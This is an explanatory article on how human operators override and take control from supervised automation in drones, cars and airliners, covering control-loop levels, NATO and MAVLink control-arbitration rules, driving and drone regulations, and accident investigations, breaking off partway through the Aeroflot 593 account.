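# Operator Override and Takeover in Supervised Autonomous Systems

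## What it means to override a supervised machine

A supervised autonomous system is a machine that runs itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Drones, robotaxis and undersea robots often work this way. An override is an operator's command that replaces the automation's command for some function, even briefly. The override is a takeover if the operator keeps control of that function until returning it to the automation, a step called the handback.

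Suppose a small drone is searching a hillside for a missing hiker. It flies parallel lines by itself and points its own camera with a gimbal, a motorised mount that turns independently of the aircraft. An operator watching the video on the ground sees a patch of orange at the edge of the picture and pushes a joystick to hold the camera on it. The operator controls the camera until they release the joystick, while the autopilot keeps flying the line.

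The camera is a payload sensor, meaning the drone carries it for the mission and does not need it to fly. An operator who points it badly may miss the hiker but will not crash the drone. A person who takes the wheel of a robotaxi and steers badly can crash the car.

Drone searches show why neither the machine nor its operator does the whole job. In *Integrating critical interface elements for intuitive single-display aviation control of UAVs*, Cooper and Goodrich designed a control screen for hand-launched search drones weighing about two pounds. The camera saw a strip roughly 30 metres wide and the drone flew at 12 metres per second, so the video covered 360 square metres of ground each second. They put the usable rate at about 200 square metres per second when somebody had to scan the video live, so the drone covers ground faster than a person can look at it. But a search that follows clues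 still needs a person close to the controls, because where to look next depends on what has just appeared on the screen.

### The loops inside the machine, and where a person can enter

Ferrell and the engineer Thomas Sheridan introduced the idea of supervisory control in 1967. Distance delayed the signals that operators of remote arms and vehicles had to act on, and Sheridan recounts in a chapter on research needs in space that supervisory control offered a way around the delay. It also helped when there was no delay but the remote machine had to react faster than a distant person could. The operator sets goals and adjusts them from time to time. A computer at the remote site closes the control loop, which means that it repeatedly measures what the machine is doing, compares that with the target and corrects the difference without waiting for the operator.

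Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. They count small adjustments to a target as monitoring, since automatic control continues. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to start a different task or to deal with an emergency by hand. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button as the doors close.

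A drone has several such loops, one inside another. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) applied Sheridan's model to unmanned aircraft and described three. The innermost loop handles guidance and motion, and keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop handles navigation, including waypoints, arrival times and no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload. The operator only occasionally attends to a further loop, which monitors the system's health.

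Each loop supplies the target for the one inside it. The search plan specifies a strip of ground, navigation turns the strip into waypoints and headings, guidance turns a heading into a bank angle, and the stabiliser turns the bank angle into movements of the control surfaces. Cooper and Goodrich number the possible commands from 0 for a control surface to 6 for coordinating several drones, with 2 for roll angle and speed, 3 for heading and altitude, and 4 for waypoints. An operator can take over at any of these levels. Someone who sets a heading replaces the waypoint follower but still relies on the autopilot to hold the bank angle. Taking over at a lower level replaces more of the automation and demands more of the operator.

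Overriding the machine also demands attention that the operator may not have. Searching depends on navigation, and navigation depends on keeping the aircraft in the air, so a failure in flying disrupts both. Cummings and colleagues point out that flying by hand uses most of an operator's mental capacity, leaving only the remainder for the outer loops of navigation and search. They attribute numerous crashes of the Predator, a large military drone, to operators who prioritized these tasks wrongly.

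Taking manual control of a drone's camera does not affect the inner flight loops. The gimbal has its own small control stack, with motors that steady the picture, a pointing loop that holds an angle, and a search pattern that chooses the angle. The joystick typically replaces the search pattern, while the motors keep steadying the picture. Military crews already separate flying from camera work. *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014) describes three-person crews with a mission commander, a vehicle operator and a payload operator. When the drone is circling a target, the vehicle operator may have nothing to do, while the payload operator moves the camera almost continuously.

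The separation is a design choice. An engineer could instead program the autopilot to circle whatever the camera is pointed at, so that pushing the camera stick would also move the aircraft. This link between operator and automation is called coupling. It includes which functions a human command affects and how the automation responds to that command.

### From advice to full takeover

Interventions differ in how much of the work the person takes on.

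| Form of intervention | Who acts | Who has authority | What the automation does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or a changed goal | The machine | The operator over the goal, the machine over how to reach it | Replans and carries on |
| Veto or stop | The machine, until the operator objects | The operator, within the time allowed | Stops, holds a safe state or proposes something else |
| Shared control | Both, on the same function | Set by the design, and sometimes the machine | Keeps computing and acting, and may push back |
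| Partial takeover | The operator on some functions, the machine on the rest | Each over its own functions | Runs the rest; on the seized function it stops, waits or keeps computing |
| Full takeover | The operator | The operator, except where the design keeps safety limits | Switches off, waits or keeps computing |

Authority here means whose command the system follows when the operator's and the automation's commands conflict. It does not increase steadily down the table. A stop button can carry complete authority without letting the operator steer, while an operator who shares a steering wheel with a computer works hard and may still be overridden.

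An operator can override a supervised machine by giving it advice or changing its goal. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes waypoint guidance, in which a remote operator clicks points on a map or a camera image, and the system fits a path to them and transmits it to the vehicle. The vehicle tries to follow the path while taking account of what its own sensors detect. It makes the final decision, so it may stray from the points. A slow connection does less harm because nobody is steering over the network. However, most of the vehicle's automation must still be working, and advice is of little use when the planner is broken.

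*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation. At step 5, the computer acts only with the operator's approval. At step 6, it acts unless the operator objects within a limited time. The evidence on which is better is mixed. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and colleagues review, operators of up to four drones performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when they had to approve each action. But each approval requires a decision, and under heavy workload these decisions accumulate. Cummings and Mitchell found that letting the system act unless vetoed could improve performance when operators were scheduling tasks for several drones.

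Operators need enough time and accurate information to use a veto effectively. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's choice of target. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. Nobody used the veto, and the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Requiring approval does not solve the problem either. In a test of attack drones by Dunlap and colleagues, operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and approved more strikes on things that were not targets.

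*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguishes traded control, in which the person and the computer are active at different times, from shared control, in which both are active at once. Engineers still use this distinction. The game-theoretic model in *Flip-Team* (2026) is a strict case of traded control, with exactly one party in control at each instant.

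There are two common ways to share. One is to blend the commands. If the operator asks for u_h and the automation for u_a, the machine receives

u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_a,

where α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 control is manual and at α = 0 it is automatic. Anything between is an intermediate coupling, an arrangement in which both keep some control. The other way works through the hands: person and motor both push on the same wheel or stick, and each push changes what the other has to work against. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, put the virtue of sharing in this direct contact, because the operator perceives the machine's intended action without waiting to see where the vehicle goes.

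Sharing control can also take authority away from the operator. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), on remote driving, describes an onboard controller that checks the operator's steering and changes it where safety requires. In *Tele-Traversability*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a simpler version as a separate mode, "safeguarded" teleoperation, in which a ground robot blocks dangerous commands but does not suggest a path. Whether the operator can override a block depends on the implementation. The researchers warn that a robot with more authority may also overrule reasonable commands, and that operators then lose trust in it.

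Abbink and colleagues prefer trading control when the machine can detect its own limits accurately and early enough for the operator to resume the task, since the operator can then safely attend to something else. They expect sharing control to be safer where conditions change suddenly. They acknowledge that this is mostly expectation. Researchers, including themselves, had usually compared shared control with manual control, and those comparisons don't show whether sharing avoids the known problems of trading.

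**Partial takeover.** The operator who takes over the drone's camera trades control of that function and leaves the others automatic. Older writing can mislead because Sheridan once used "shared control" for this arrangement, in which a person directly controls some variables and supervises the rest. Considering each function separately avoids the confusion, since only the person is controlling the camera and only the autopilot is controlling the flight path.

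What the displaced search pattern does during an override matters a good deal at handback. If it switched off, the operator must remember to restart it. If it paused, it resumes from a place the aircraft has already left. If it kept computing, it has an up-to-date angle ready, but the gimbal may be pointing elsewhere, and the first automatic command can jerk the picture away. If it kept moving the camera, for example by recentring it whenever the operator eased off the stick, the operator never had full control of the camera, and the arrangement was closer to shared control.

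In a **full takeover**, a remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes, taking over the whole driving task. On a drone, the autopilot usually keeps the lowest-level control even in a full takeover. Cooper and Goodrich assume that it always does, so even their hands-on operator commands a heading or a bank angle and never moves the control surfaces directly.

Stronger interventions are not reliably harder for the person making them. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by mental effort, meaning how much planning and ongoing correction they need. Detailed control can rely on practised routine and take only slightly more effort. A skilled camera operator may find it easier to steer the camera with the stick than to work out what new goal would send it to the same spot.

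### Three meanings of "stable"

Engineers ask whether a system stays stable when a person steps in, and they may mean any of three things by it.

A control engineer asks whether the loop is stable, meaning that a limited disturbance produces only a limited error, which dies away once the disturbance ends. The error e(t) is the difference at time t between the angle the camera should have and the angle it has. A person can make the loop unstable without making any mistake of judgment. Sheridan gives the example of a remote arm that pushes back on the operator's hand with the forces it meets. Theory and experiment have both shown that the system becomes unstable if that force arrives late and keeps acting on the hand the operator is steering with. Operators avoid this instability by moving a little, waiting and moving again.

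A mission planner has to determine whether the plan is still valid, meaning that the vehicle can complete the remaining steps from its current position with the fuel and time left, and that those steps would still achieve the goal. By Cooper and Goodrich's figures, a camera that stays pointed at one spot for twenty seconds leaves about 7,200 square metres unsearched, roughly the area of a football pitch, even if the gimbal settled perfectly within the first second.

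When there are several vehicles, they must also stay coordinated, which requires safe distances and a consistent division of the work. Suppose three drones have split the hillside between them and one turns back to fill the gap in its strip. This repairs its own plan, but it is now late for the next strip and may be in another drone's way.

### What a takeover buys and what it costs

The case for letting people take over is that they can correct the machine's errors. Cooper and Goodrich expect that some situations will always require direct human control, because nobody planned for them or because they push the automation outside its limits. The orange patch on the hillside is a mild example, since the search pattern has no rule for it but the operator can still respond to it.

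The same joystick also lets the operator introduce errors. Sheridan and Hennessy's group recognized early that supervisory control reduces manual work but leaves the system dependent on human decisions, and so exposed to human mistakes. Sibley and colleagues cite a 2012 report to the US Congress that found human factors in about 68% of mishaps with unmanned aircraft. This rules out assuming that an operator can only make the system safer. But it does not show that the automation would have done better alone, since crews were flying much of the time and badly designed displays contributed to many of the incidents.

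*Flip Co-op* (2025) links failed handovers of control to incidents ranging from autopilot disengagements in aircraft to crashes of autonomous road vehicles. One reason is that a person who has only been watching understands the situation less well at the start, and studies have found that such people take longer to re-engage. Their skills can suffer too. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated process using an automated fault-finder that was occasionally wrong. About half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. Those with the most automation also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

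A takeover is worthwhile when the expected harm from leaving the machine in charge exceeds the expected harm from the operator's control plus any harm from the transfer itself. Operators cannot measure any of these directly. Sheridan and Hennessy note that operators act on how trustworthy the system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. Operators who trust the machine too little do by hand what it was doing well. Operators can also trust it too much. In a 1982 study by Wood that Sheridan and Hennessy cite, relative novices handed a task to a computer despite having evidence in front of them that they could do it better and faster themselves.

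## What standards, manuals and rules say about taking control

Designers of a machine that a person can take over must decide in advance who may take control of which functions and what the machine does next. Technical standards and regulations record many of these decisions. They are good evidence of what designers and regulators chose, but only weakly support the claim that those choices work, because a committee can agree on an override message without testing whether a tired operator can send it.

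### Taking over a camera

STANAG 4586 is a NATO standard meant to let a ground station from one member country operate a drone from another. Most military drones had their own radio links and message formats, so a station built for one could not control another. A draft of the standard's third edition divides what a station can do into five levels.

| Level | What the ground station can do |
|---|---|
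| 1 | Receive the sensor's pictures and data indirectly, through some other system |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

The levels are independent, so a station can control the camera at level 3 with no control over the aircraft. In the hillside search, a mountain rescue team could carry out a partial takeover by controlling the camera from its own station while the crew that launched the drone kept flying it. The published version of the third edition dates from November 2012, according to EverySpec's *STANAG 4586* (2012), and GlobalSpec lists another edition from April 2017, so current systems may differ from the draft in detail.

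To take a function, a station sends an authorisation request that names the function and carries one of four modes: relinquish, request, override, or a broadcast to find out what is available. The aircraft, or software that translates between the standard and that type of aircraft, replies. If another station already holds the function, the reply is a refusal unless the new station has sent an override. The override succeeds only if the station holding the function is not asserting override itself.

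This prevents the camera from swinging between two crews, but it favours whichever crew took control first, whatever its reasons. A crew that asserts override out of habit becomes very hard to displace.

A payload operator's control is less secure, because the station controlling the aircraft can take the camera back by specifically requesting it. This priority makes sense, since the people flying may need the camera to see where they are going, though the payload operator loses sight of whatever they were watching. The draft is not quite consistent on this point. Its rules for the reply require the aircraft to refuse any second station that has not sent an override, with no exception for the crew that is flying. The crew's request probably has to carry the override mode, but two manufacturers could read the rules differently, and then the same button would reclaim the camera on one drone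 but not on another.

All of these rules concern one ground station displacing another. In the running example, the operator competes for the camera with the search pattern, which is software on the aircraft. MAVLink, a set of messages that drones and their ground stations use to communicate, covers that case too. Under MAVLink's *Gimbal Protocol (v2)*, pointing commands can come from a search pattern in the autopilot, a tracking program on an onboard computer or a person at a ground station. They all go to one piece of software, the gimbal manager, and only the manager may command the gimbal. A "configure" message sets which source has primary control and which has secondary control, and the manager ignores commands from any other source.

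If an operator bumps the joystick before the ground station has claimed control of the camera, the bump has no effect on the camera. After that, the joystick sets an angle or a turning speed on a scale from −1 to 1. The manager can slow the turn when the camera is zoomed in, because a small movement then shifts the picture a long way. Meanwhile, the autopilot continually sends the gimbal data on how the aircraft is moving and which way it is about to turn, so the gimbal can compensate.

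The scheme prevents conflicts only if every program on the drone cooperates. A program should send the configure message once to take control and once to give it up, since two programs that sent it continuously would keep taking the gimbal from each other. Before taking control, it should check who has it. If the autopilot is using the camera for a mission, the ground station should ask the operator to confirm the takeover. QGroundControl, a ground-station program, checks who has control by comparing its own identity with that of the primary controller in the manager's status reports. MAVLink's suggested rate for those reports is about five per second, so the station's information can be a fifth of a second old.

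### Taking over a car

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane without the driver's help. In MarkLines' copy of the regulation, an active system performs the driving task instead of the driver and must manage every situation, including failures, but the driver can override it at any time. The original version, which the European Union published in 2021 and Lexploria reproduces, gives the right to override in the same words, so later amendments have not changed it. The regulation is still changing in other respects. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a July proposal from trade associations of carmakers and parts suppliers about how national authorities approve the systems.

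When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must switch off at once. If the driver does not respond, the car must be able to stop on its own.

The NATO and MAVLink camera standards establish which station is in control, but they don't address whether its operator is looking elsewhere. The rule about screens addresses this problem. Switching off a film removes one distraction, but the driver still has to work out what is happening on the road.

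A separate UN rule covers driver control assistance systems, which also steer and manage speed but leave the driver responsible for supervising them and doing the rest of the driving. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems support the driver but do not replace them, and only a true automated driving system may let the driver disengage. The text also allows for an assistance system that temporarily provides only steering or only speed control, which drops it from level 2 to level 1 on the scale used by the engineering body SAE. A driver who takes over the steering while the car keeps managing its speed has made a partial takeover of this kind.

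Turning the wheel therefore means something different in the two kinds of car. It is a correction when the car has an assistance system, because the driver was supposed to be watching all along. Automated lane keeping allows the driver to stop watching for hazards, so an override hands that whole job back to someone who may have been reading.

### Flying drones without a pilot at the stick

American drone rules may soon take the opposite approach. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed new regulations, called Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). They would cover drones that fly at low altitude, out of sight of anyone responsible for them, to deliver packages, survey land or spray crops. When the proposal came out, operators needed individual waivers for such flights.

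DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes the FAA as saying that the industry has come to rely on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight", partly because nobody is aboard to take the controls. The agency expects the pilot's role to keep shrinking. An operations supervisor would be responsible for safety, with flight coordinators added where needed. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* describes the coordinators' job as monitoring flights and intervening if necessary. Neither role would require an FAA pilot's certificate.

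This proposal still allows intervention, but in a narrower form. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, flight coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation and would not control the aircraft directly. For example, a coordinator could send a drone to a new waypoint or order it home, but could not manually steer it around a tree.

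Industry groups and many operators objected that this removes a safety backup and would ground existing businesses that depend on skilled pilots. In September, a commentary in DroneXL (2025) proposed adding an option for low-risk flights and leaving most of Part 108 unchanged. Under this option, a certificated pilot would be responsible for each flight and would either fly by hand with an ordinary controller or supervise a simple pre-programmed route, such as a mapping run. The commentary rejected the simplified user interface that the FAA had proposed for fully autonomous flights.

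The value of direct control depends largely on what is likely to fail. If the automation chooses a bad route or landing spot while the motors and radio still work, a pilot with direct control can rescue the aircraft, but a coordinator has to send the correction through the software that made the mistake. If the radio link fails, neither of them can help, and a drone out of sight needs automation good enough to finish the flight alone. A manufacturer that has built such automation may reasonably ask how often a distant pilot would improve on it. The commenters' case is strongest for work where the plan changes from minute to minute, such as a search that follows clues or a close inspection of a damaged structure. It is weaker for a delivery route that the same drone flies forty times a day, because a pilot would seldom have anything to correct.

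The FAA has not yet published its final Part 108 rule. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, it reopened comments in January 2026, but only on right-of-way, the radio signals by which aircraft announce their position, and the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. It sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the contents were not public. The review was still going on as of 3 December, four days before the rule was due, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

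### The choices a designer has to make

Designers must decide how much an operator has to do to take control. In a car, the driver overrides the system by moving the controls, so the designer needs a threshold that separates a deliberate turn from a knee brushing the wheel. If the threshold is too low, the driver may take over by accident without knowing it. If it is too high, the driver has to struggle against the system in an emergency. The designer can also require the push to last for a moment, which filters out accidental bumps but delays the takeover. At 108 km/h, a car travels 3 metres in each tenth of a second spent confirming the push.

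A drone's ground station can separate claiming control of the camera from moving it, as MAVLink does, and also require confirmation. This makes accidental takeovers much less likely, and the delay usually does little harm with a camera. If the operator needs two seconds to read and dismiss a pop-up, the search drone flies 24 metres and the orange patch may leave the picture, but the drone can go back. The same pop-up would be dangerous for a driver trying to take over the steering.

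The designer also has to decide whether two parties may act on the same function at once. NATO's draft allows different stations to control the aircraft and the camera, but never allows two stations to control one camera. This makes it clear who is responsible for where the camera points. However, even a small correction then requires a complete change of control, and the new controller has to start from settings that suit the machine's current state. In the crash of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, for example, a lever on the second console was in the wrong position.

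MAVLink lets a tracking program keep primary control of the camera and give the ground station secondary control, so the operator can adjust the view without stopping the tracking. Whoever writes the gimbal manager decides how the two commands combine. Suppose the tracker commands 40 degrees to the left and the operator commands 50. A manager that averages the two points the camera at 45 degrees. One that treats the operator's command as an offset points it at 50 and keeps the extra 10 degrees as the target moves. A third might give the primary controller priority and stay at 40. All three comply with the protocol, and an operator who has learned one will misjudge the others.

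Some rules also cover what happens when the operator stops responding or loses contact. Regulation 157 has the car stop if the driver does not respond. Stopping requires no further decisions, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Robotaxi companies face a similar choice in their policies on remote operation. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in flight. NATO's draft requires an emergency plan for failures such as a lost radio link, and the crew chooses the plan before the flight. Plans differ in how much priority they give to recovering the aircraft versus finishing the mission. With such a plan, the aircraft always has instructions to follow, but the crew chooses them without knowing where the aircraft will be or what it will have found when the failure occurs. For example, a return route that was clear before the flight may later cross another drone's search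 strip.

A camera can stay reserved for an operator who loses contact in the middle of a takeover. Under NATO's draft, a station's hold on a payload ends when the station breaks the connection. A MAVLink ground station is supposed to send a message releasing the gimbal, which it cannot do if it has lost its link. The gimbal manager will then keep the camera reserved unless the manager has a timeout or another program claims the camera. Meanwhile, the aircraft flies its lines normally with the camera pointed at ground it has already passed. A timeout fixes this, but a short one takes the camera away from an operator whose radio has had only brief interference.

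Handback needs its own conditions. Some aircraft have a single directional antenna and can't easily communicate with two stations at once. NATO's draft therefore lets the receiving station's request wait for a separate message that coordinates the switch. That message may take up to a second to arrive, in which time the search drone flies 12 metres.

Returning the camera to the automation is less orderly. A MAVLink program releases control by setting the controller's identity to zero, but this doesn't determine where the camera should point. An operator can also use a separate command to keep the camera on a location. When that command is cancelled, the manager goes back to manual input if there is any, and otherwise moves the camera to a neutral position. On the hillside, the camera would stay in neutral instead of resuming the search pattern until the mission sent its next pointing command.

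A gimbal may measure its sideways angle from north or from the nose of the aircraft, so the same number can point the camera in different directions. Suppose the operator holds the camera at 90 degrees from north, which is east, while the drone turns from a northbound line to a southbound one. If the search pattern then resumes and commands 90 degrees from the nose, the camera swings round to the west. A designer can prevent this by converting the angle before the automation resumes, or by refusing the handback until the two angles agree. Refusing is safer for the picture, but the operator has to keep control of the camera a little longer after finishing with it.

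## Accident investigations: how transfers of control have gone wrong

While standards record what designers intended to happen when a person takes control, accident investigators can often work out what did happen, sometimes to the second, from flight recorders, cockpit recordings and interviews. In the crashes at Nogales, Nagoya and Mezhdurechensk, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the aircraft's engines and control surfaces were working when the trouble began. The people and the automation interfered with each other, in a different way each time.

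Only the Nogales crash involved a drone. It was the first crash of an unmanned aircraft that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had investigated (Werfelman, 2007, *Reining in the UAs*). The airliner crashes are still relevant to drones because airliner crews also supervise automation and override it.

### A camera lever that became a fuel valve

In April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B to watch the Mexican border at night. The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Either console could do either job, so the pilot could move to the second if the first failed.

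Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on whether the console was used for flying or for the camera. On the flying console, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed the valve, and pulling it back turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, pushing it forward widened the iris to let more light into the lens, pulling it back narrowed the iris, and the middle position locked it. Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

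According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot began a two-hour shift at 03:00 on 25 April. Soon afterwards a screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. At 03:32:57 the pilot transferred control to the camera console. One second later the recorder showed the lever in its stop position, and three seconds after that an engine-out warning appeared.

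The checklist for a frozen console addressed this hazard by having the pilot set the new console's levers to match the old ones before transferring control, with a pilot in each seat ready to switch back. The pilot told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. The agency's procedures also called for a technician to act as co-pilot during the switch, but the technician in the room did not. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training record listed five events he had not completed, including the handover procedures on the ground and in the air.

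He also had little chance of seeing what he had done. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explained that the flying console normally showed engine data over the main picture and turned the figures red when something was wrong. The camera console normally left this data off because a camera operator doesn't need it, and it was off that night. A lower screen showed engine warnings, but they were mixed in with other warnings and not sorted by urgency. The station sounded the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link.

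So the pilot gained control of the engine without the display that went with it. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He and the technician believed that the second console had frozen too, so they shut off the ground transmitter to trigger the aircraft's lost-link routine. The aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and circle until someone regained contact, but it could not climb with its engine off. The last data arrived at 03:35:03, about two minutes after the transfer.

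To save battery power, the aircraft switched off its satellite radio, which also disabled the automatic engine restart. An instructor then walked into the station and saw that the levers were set wrong, but the aircraft had already dropped too low for a radio signal to reach it. It hit the ground at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt. From the recorded data, the NTSB concluded that the second console had been working all along and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

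A Coast Guard crew had done this in July 2004, when they accidentally cut off the fuel to an Altair, a very similar drone from the same manufacturer, while switching operating positions. They restarted the engine.

The NTSB named two probable causes of the Nogales crash: the pilot did not use the checklist, and no flight instructor was with him, although he had been allowed to fly only on that condition. The contributing factors were repeated console lockups that nobody had explained, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and the border agency's inadequate supervision of the programme. Before takeoff that evening, the technician had fixed a fault on the flying console by swapping circuit boards between the two consoles. The NTSB warned that such a swap can move the fault to the backup console.

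Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, put more weight on the design. They argued that the station should have warned the pilot and blocked the transfer, because designers have to allow for operator error. The Altair event supports their argument, since a different crew had made the same mistake and better discipline from one pilot would not have removed the hazard.

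A proposal made after the crash would have blocked any transfer while the two consoles' levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess it because neither the border agency nor the manufacturer had released the details. Pilots switch consoles when one has frozen, and a frozen console may report its lever positions wrongly or not at all. A block that relied on those reports could prevent the pilot from taking control of an aircraft that nobody was flying. Comparing the new console's levers with the last command the aircraft received would avoid this. So would bumpless transfer, in which the new controller starts from the old one's output.

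Mismatched settings have since brought down another drone of this type, in Nevada. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot had switched off the autopilot's altitude hold without knowing that the throttle was wrongly configured. With the hold off, the throttle commanded reverse thrust. The pilot turned back towards base with what seemed to be an engine problem and let the aircraft get too slow, and it stalled.

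Camera faults can also endanger a drone if the pilot is steering by the picture. In November 2006 a console locked up during a flight of another of the border agency's Predator Bs, and the pilot ordered the aircraft home. During the landing a fault changed the camera's view, and the pilot steered the aircraft off the side of the runway. The search drone's camera would be just as critical if a person used it to land.

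### Pushing against an autopilot that keeps trimming

China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The crew had overridden the autopilot on one control surface, and the autopilot had counteracted their input by moving a larger surface.

Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower an airliner's nose. The elevator, a hinged flap, follows the pilot's control wheel. The tailplane that carries it can also tilt slowly. This adjustment, called trimming, means the pilot or autopilot does not have to hold the elevator off-centre for long. The whole tailplane has about three times the elevator's area, so moving it one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevator one degree.

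On this aircraft, pushing the wheel hard enough disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevator, but the autopilot still controlled the tailplane and kept tilting it to return the aircraft to its set path. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives the sequence. In the table, a more negative tailplane angle pushes the nose further up.

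| Local time | Crew | Automation | Tailplane angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | The first officer, flying by hand, triggers the go-around lever by accident | Selects a climb away from the runway and adds thrust | −5.3° |
| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots; the first officer keeps pushing the nose down | Begins tilting the tailplane to raise the nose | −5.3°, moving |
| 20:14:37 | The first officer is still pushing | Has tilted the tailplane almost to its limit | −12.3° |
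| 20:14:49 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots | Leaves the tailplane where it is | −12.3° |
| 20:14:57 | The first officer has eased his push slightly | Stall protection adds thrust | −12.3° |
| 20:15:03 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | No longer flying the aircraft | −12.3° |
| 20:15:11 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | No longer flying the aircraft | −12.3°, starting back |

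The extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The aircraft climbed steeply, reached a pitch of more than 52 degrees, and stalled. It hit the ground at about 20:15:45, only 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever.

Disconnecting the autopilots gave the crew sole control at 20:14:49, but the autopilots had left the tailplane set strongly nose-up. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. The commission thought the captain did not know the tailplane's position even when he took the controls himself.

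A display showed the crew that the autopilot was in go-around mode, and the captain pointed this out to the first officer more than once. But selecting landing mode directly did not cancel a go-around. The pilots first had to choose other modes for both the vertical and the horizontal path, which they apparently did not know. The first officer also seems to have pressed the trim switch on his control wheel three times, but the switch did nothing while the autopilots were on.

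Two small indicators between the seats showed the tailplane's position, and two wheels beside them turned as it moved, but it was night and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had originally designed a sound, the whooler, to accompany tailplane movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command.

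The manual described the override as protection against a faulty autopilot and warned pilots never to override one that was working normally, but it did not explain how to tell the difference. The captain may also have expected the aircraft to behave like the Boeing 747s he had flown before.

Other crews had survived similar conflicts in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 case, an Airbus A310 approaching Moscow pitched up violently three times before its pilots regained control, according to an NTSB letter (1994). In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled on the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet.

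Airbus classed the change as "recommended". China Airlines decided to make it when its flight control computers were next sent for repair, but none were sent before the crash. The aircraft was above 800 feet when the tailplane reached its limit, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered that the change would have prevented the conflict. The French authorities made the change compulsory in August 1994, and China Airlines had completed it by 7 September.

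The NTSB went further, asking for the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, and for an alert whenever the tailplane moved. Boeing and Douglas airliners already had several such protections, including switches that stopped the trim when a pilot moved the control column the other way. Airbus had kept the 400-foot limit because it expected pilots to make only slight corrections so close to the ground. The NTSB replied that the tailplane would still have time to reach the end of its range before landing. This argument is strong when a pilot is fighting the autopilot, but weaker when a pilot accidentally knocks the wheel during an automatic landing in fog.

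### A partial takeover that nobody noticed

A month before the Nagoya crash, a different kind of override brought down Aeroflot flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong. It crashed in good weather near Mezhdurechensk in Siberia at 00:58 local time on 23 March 1994, according to the *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994). All 75 people on board died.

The captain had let his children visit the cockpit. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March 1994*, his daughter sat in his seat while he turned the aircraft by changing the autopilot's settings. His son then took the seat and asked if he could turn the wheel. The boy turned it slightly, with a force of 8 to 10 kilograms, held it for a few seconds and returned it to the centre.

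The captain then told the autopilot to bring the aircraft back on course. This required moving the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, but the wheel was being held still. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the force on the wheel rose to 12 or 13 kilograms, and a torque limiter, a type of safety clutch, disconnected the autopilot's motor from the ailerons. The autopilot stayed engaged for everything else. The aircraft began rolling to the right at 2.5 degrees per second. At that rate, it would take 18 seconds to go from level flight to a 45-degree bank.

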